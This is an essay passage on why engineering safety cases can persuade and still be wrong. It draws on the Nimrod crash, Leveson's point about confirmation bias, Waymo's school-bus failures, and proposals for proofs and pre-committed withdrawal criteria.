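A safety case can convince its readers and still be wrong. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, completed in 2005. The next year, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. More than 40 percent of the hazards it listed were still open. Haddon-Cave blamed, among other things, a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A robotaxi company whose vehicles have driven hundreds of millions of miles could easily make the same assumption.

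Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, attributes the problem to confirmation bias in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and may overlook other evidence. She recommends trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. The company that builds the car usually writes its safety case and has a financial interest in the conclusion.

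The logic of a safety case is also looser than that of a proof, because its premises can be true and its conclusion false. For example, a car could pass 3,000 school-bus tests and still fail to stop for a school bus. Waymo reported successful validation before it installed its fix, but its cars continued to pass school buses.

Defenders of safety cases reply that proofs cover too little to replace them. A proof about the school-bus program applies only if the detector works, the brakes respond and the list of dangers is complete. No theorem establishes those conditions for a real street, so engineers still need an argument that connects the proof to the car. Proofs can also be wrong in practice, as the errors in the verification competitions show.

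That reply is right about the need for a safety case, but it doesn't answer Leveson's complaint about bias. A proof is valuable inside a safety case because its author's bias cannot make an invalid step valid, and a separate program can check each step. Assessors can try to refute the rest of the safety case by asking which hazards the author left out, which assumption would do the most damage if it were false, and whether any tests were excluded.

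Before release, a company can also commit to withdrawing the claim if a specified result occurs. The example company could announce that it will take its cars off the road at school times if they commit a second violation in any 10,000 encounters. If Waymo had made a promise like this in November 2025 and published how often its cars met stopped school buses, outsiders could have used Austin's bus cameras to help check whether the company was keeping its promise.
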